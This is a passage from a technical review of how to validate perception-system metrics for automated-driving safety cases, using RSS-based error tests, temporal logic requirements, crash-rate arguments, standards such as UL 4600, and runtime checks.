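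The limit of one miss in five frames is also much stricter than a recall of 80%. If a detector misses 20% of frames at random, 26% of all five-frame sequences contain at least two misses. If it misses 2%, the figure is 0.4%. The requirement allows no exceptions, so neither detector meets it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a similar requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 metres to the nearest metre. No current perception system can do that every time, so a usable requirement also needs a permitted failure rate.

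Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of street videos. Its log-average miss rate, an average over several levels of false detections, was 29% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These figures do not show whether the detector meets any of the three requirements. Most pedestrians in the videos are much closer than 50 metres, none of the videos come from Britain, and the researchers did not yet have the software to check for repeated misses.

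They also set aside the rule that the car should not stop unnecessarily. A detector that reported pedestrians at every empty crossing could therefore meet all three requirements.

### Errors that permit a forbidden action

A requirement like "within 50 centimetres" is a rough substitute for what matters, which is whether the error could lead the vehicle to do something unsafe. *PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, makes this exact with the help of RSS, the set of formulas for safe distances. As Hoss and colleagues explain, the tester works out which actions RSS permits in the perceived scene and which it permits in the true one. If A(s) is the set of actions that RSS permits in scene s, perception is unsafe when:

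A(perceived scene) contains an action that is not in A(true scene)

In the earlier example with a safe distance of 22.9 metres, reporting a car at 24 metres when it is really at 21 is unsafe by this test. The reverse error makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, but it is safe by this test because braking is still allowed in the true scene. The test applies equally to changing lanes or turning, so it doesn't need a separate error limit for each manoeuvre.

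The vehicle can't run this test while driving because it has no access to the true scene, but it can allow for its uncertainty. In slides on the method, Czarnecki has perception report a set of credible scenes instead of a single one, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of them. As long as the set includes the true scene, every action classified as safe is safe under RSS. For example, if perception reports a gap of 20 to 28 metres, the vehicle has to brake because the gap might be only 20.

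Perception must then produce a set that contains the true scene often enough. It could do this by reporting a huge set, but the vehicle would hardly ever be allowed to move. There may even be no action that is safe in every credible scene. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) applies the same approach to controllers in general. When no such action exists, its method tries to calculate a new setting for an action, such as a different braking strength, that is safe in all of the scenes.

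*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) replaces the all-or-nothing condition with a risk threshold. The vehicle keeps enough distance that the probability of needing more stays below the threshold. Suppose the estimated speed of the car in front has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and the threshold is one in a thousand. The vehicle then has to allow for the car being 1.5 m/s slower than estimated, which increases the safe distance from 22.9 metres to 25.4. Better perception would let it follow more closely at the same risk. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the error model has to be accurate for rare, large errors.

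### Objects that could require a response

RSS can show how accurately the vehicle must perceive an object, but testers also need to know which objects to include. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, determine which objects are relevant on motorways without assuming a particular planner. They start from the minimum that German traffic law requires of any vehicle, and count an object as relevant if, in the worst case, the law would require the vehicle to respond to it.

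For a car ahead that is moving away, the law requires the vehicle to be able to stop even if that car brakes suddenly. The car ahead is therefore relevant if the free gap is no larger than the RSS safe distance, calculated with extreme values. The researchers assume that the vehicle takes 1.5 seconds to react, accelerates at 10 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 7 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, the safe distance is 187 metres.

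In recordings of German motorways, cars ahead were relevant at up to about 250 metres, and other vehicles, including cars approaching from behind, at up to 400. Cars behind are relevant because the law forbids drivers to impede them unnecessarily. Mori and colleagues point out that even Cirrus, a dataset aimed at motorway driving, has a sensor range of only 250 metres. A benchmark built on it would leave out relevant vehicles beyond that range.

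The distances are long partly because the worst case assumes extreme acceleration. Accelerating at 10 m/s² for 1.5 seconds would take the vehicle from 130 to 184 km/h. With a more realistic 2 m/s², the distance falls from 187 metres to 100. Overestimating the distance is reasonable when the aim is to include every important object, but including many harmless objects in a score makes it harder to tell safe detectors from unsafe ones.

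Mori and colleagues have not yet validated their definition. They propose testing it by removing all supposedly irrelevant objects from the input of a model that predicts human driving. If the model's predictions get worse, at least one of those objects mattered.

### Requirements on how perception behaves over time

Both of these methods assess one moment at a time, but the problem in the Tempe crash was a classification that kept changing. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a language for stating requirements on perception over time. It extends temporal logic with statements about the objects in each frame, including their classes, confidence values and positions.

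One of their requirements is that perception must assign a class to each new object within a second, and that the class must not change until the object disappears. In the logic, this becomes:

□ ∀Id₁@x. ((C(Id₁) = 0 → P) ∧ (C(Id₁) > 0 → Q))

P = ◇(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □ ∃Id₂. (Id₂ = Id₁ ∧ C(Id₂) > 0))

Q = □ ∀Id₃. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₃ = Id₁) → C(Id₃) = C(Id₁))

The expression ∀Id₁@x means "for every object Id₁ in the current frame", and x marks the current moment. C is the object's class, or 0 if it has none yet. τ − x is the number of seconds since x, and F − x is the number of frames. P requires an object without a class to get one within a second, and Q requires an object with a class to keep that class in every later frame where the object appears.

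The researchers checked this on six frames from KITTI, using the output of a camera detector called SqueezeDet. These are the entries for object 2:

| Time (s) | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
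| 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The output violates the requirement at 0.08 seconds, when the label changes from cyclist to pedestrian. The check needs no ground truth because it tests only whether the output is consistent, so it can't detect consistent mistakes. Uber's software would have met this requirement if it had classified the woman in Tempe as a vehicle throughout.

The main objection to the method is that people have to write the requirements and prepare the data. Hekmatnejad and colleagues numbered the objects in these frames by hand, and the numbering has mistakes. The box for object 2 at 0.16 seconds is much narrower than the others and almost coincides with the box for object 3 in the previous frame, so that change of class is probably a numbering error. The formula is also flawed, because P as printed requires the object to be present in every frame until the recording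 ends. A car that is classified on time and then drives out of view would violate the formula, though it meets the requirement as worded.

An advantage of the method is that once someone has written a formula, a computer can apply it to any number of recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used another formula to look for objects that vanish when nothing is blocking them, and found inconsistent labels in 17 of KITTI's 21 tracking sequences. Checking a sequence of 390 images took less than two seconds. These labels serve as ground truth, so mistakes in them affect every score that relies on them.

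### Connecting detector errors to crashes

A safety case has to connect such requirements to a claim about the whole vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that existing safety cases might contain a claim about crashes per mile and another about a detector's accuracy, but no argument that leads from one to the other. They supply it with a template:

1. For each hazard, define the dangerous situation and the pattern of perception errors that could cause a crash in it.
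2. Multiply how often the situation occurs, how often the error pattern occurs in that situation, and how often the pattern then causes a crash.
3. Add up the results for all hazards, plus an allowance for hazards that the analysis missed.

Their example is a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, using the lidar detector PointPillars at ten frames a second. As in the earlier example of a stopped car, nine misses make the tracker drop the car and five more can lead to a crash, so the dangerous pattern is at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the approach. The researchers measured how often the detector missed the car directly ahead, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval in the calculation:

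| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

At most 4.3% of scenes are crowded, and after weighting for this, the chance of the dangerous pattern is at most 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres and, to be cautious, that the pattern always causes a crash. They express the result as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 40 km/h the car makes 80 approaches an hour, so the limit is 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours.

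The calculation also shows where more testing would help most, which an overall recall figure would not. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because testing only 67 frames leaves so much uncertainty. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the limit would be about nine times lower without any change to the detector.

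However, the argument assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If the detector misses one stopped car in a thousand in this way, the chance of the dangerous pattern is at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the supposed upper limit.

### What the standards require

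ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in car electronics, is a poor fit for perception because it assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component should do and then remove every deviation. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Three newer documents deal with perception more directly.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without any fault, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian in bad weather. Its 2019 predecessor already required developers to identify the conditions that can trigger such behaviour, but left open how to test perception, according to Hoss and colleagues. For self-driving vehicles, the 2022 edition suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how.

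ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the existing standards to machine learning, assumes that developers already have target metrics and error rates for the AI component, and covers how to meet them. Neither it nor the existing standards cover the hardest step, which is working out which error rate is low enough.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. The draft that preceded its first edition, reviewed by Hoss and colleagues, requires developers to use at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate as evidence that perception works well enough, and lets them add other metrics. The third edition, from 2023, likewise leaves developers to choose the pass marks.

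No particular average precision counts as evidence of safety under any of these documents. A developer could meet the draft's minimum with two rates averaged over a public dataset, so an assessor still has to ask how those rates relate to crashes.

### How much driving a claim needs

A developer could skip this argument and just drive the finished vehicle until the record is long enough. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the test must be so long that a vehicle with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

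T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would need 300 days to complete the required 3 million hours, provided that no failures occur. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. A change to the software may also mean starting again. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap".

Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework avoids the problem by splitting the claim into parts that are easier to test. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. The developer records 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively.

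Because a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters could still fail in the next one, the researchers estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2). This gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If such encounters happen once every 11 hours, this is a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A developer testing only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so splitting the claim reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

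The smaller test is enough only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in a thousand, heavy spray hides the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar. The car then fails at least once in a thousand encounters, about 90 times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of including no such case. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that joint misses are rarer than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the developer would need about 270,000 encounters without one, and splitting was meant to avoid a test that large.

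Developers can still gather evidence about joint failures by testing in the conditions most likely to cause them, such as spray, fog and darkness. The framework includes a separate analysis of dependence between sensors. It then combines the estimates in a simulation that repeatedly draws random scenarios and sensor failures, and checks which uncertain quantities most affect the risk. This approach needs far less driving, but it replaces a simple statistical argument with many assumptions about the system and its surroundings, each of which needs its own evidence.

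### Safety performance indicators

Some of those assumptions will prove wrong, or become wrong as roads and vehicles change. In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement taken while the vehicles are in service to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

If the claim is that the dangerous pattern of misses occurs on at most one in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car, the indicator could be the number of approaches on which it occurred. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 80 approaches an hour for ten hours a day makes 800,000 approaches daily, so the claim allows 80 such events a day. If the logs contain 200 in a day, the claim is false, even if nobody has crashed. Engineers learn this within days, whereas recalls and police citations usually come after the vehicle has done something wrong.

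Missed detections are hard to count because vehicles in service have no ground truth. Engineers can find some misses afterwards, because a stopped car that first appears in the object list at 15 metres must have been there when the vehicle was 40 metres away. They can also rerun recordings through slower, more accurate software. But the count will still omit any object that no sensor or software ever detects.

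Other indicators test the assumptions behind a claim. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring how often a vehicle meets scenes unlike its training data. One way is to train a network to compress and reconstruct the training images, then look for new images that it reconstructs badly. If such images become more common, the original test results are weaker evidence about current driving, although the detector may still handle an unfamiliar image correctly.

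### Runtime checks

Unlike an indicator, which helps engineers find a problem later, a runtime check has to catch an error while the vehicle can still respond. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines two simple checks that need little computing power.

One check divides the road into a grid and marks a cell as occupied if the lidar received reflections from an obstacle there. If an occupied cell lies outside every reported object, perception has probably missed something. If a reported object covers no occupied cells, it probably doesn't exist. The other check tests whether each object's motion is physically possible. If perception reports a car travelling at 13.9 m/s but its bounding box moves only 5 metres in half a second, the speed and the positions can't both be right.

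Buerkle and colleagues aim to catch position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 m/s. They report high precision and recall in simulation with artificial errors. The grid reliably catches only position errors that place an object too far away, but these are usually the dangerous ones.

Smaller errors can still matter when the gap is close to the safe distance, so the planner needs a margin at least as large as the errors the check misses. The grid also relies on lidar, so it can't show an object that the lidar did not hit. The vehicle has to assume the worst whenever it suspects an error, so a false alarm may make it brake unnecessarily.

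### A procedure for checking a metric

These methods can be combined into a procedure for deciding whether a metric supports a particular safety claim:

1. Write the claim as a rate, with the conditions in which it applies. For example: "In daylight in Britain, perception errors make the vehicle fail to stop for a pedestrian at fewer than one in 100,000 occupied crossings."
2. List the perception errors that could make the claim false with the planner the vehicle will use. Hazard analysis suggests candidates, and running the planner with and without each error shows which ones change its action.
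3. Construct small cases with and without each of these errors, and check that the metric gets worse when the error is present. Add harmless errors and check that they do not hide the dangerous ones.
4. Derive a formula that turns the metric's value into a limit on the rate in the claim, and write down every assumption it needs. Without such a formula, the metric may help to rank detectors but can't support the claim.
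5. Fix the pass mark, then measure the metric on new recordings from the stated conditions. Use the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, and allow for repeated frames of the same object.
6. Drive the vehicle in closed loop, in simulation and on a test track, with errors of the kind the metric counts. Check that the resulting failures are no more frequent than the formula predicts.
7. Choose an indicator for each important assumption, and repeat the procedure when the detector, the planner or the driving conditions change.

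For the crossing claim, mean average precision fails step 3 of this procedure because it does not account for where a missed pedestrian is. It fails step 4 because no formula converts the score into a rate of failed stops.

A better candidate is the share of approaches on which, once the vehicle is within 50 metres, perception misses a pedestrian on the crossing in at least two frames out of five consecutive ones. If the vehicle always stops when there is no such lapse, this share is an upper limit on the rate of failures caused by misses. Position errors would need a separate metric. If the developer does not split the claim, it would need about 300,000 recorded approaches with no lapse to show with 95% confidence that the lapse rate is no more than one in 100,000.

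The metric's validity also depends on the tracker, because the metric counts a single missed frame as harmless. If the carmaker installs a tracker that drops a pedestrian after one miss, the share of bad approaches stays the same, but it is no longer an upper limit on failed stops.
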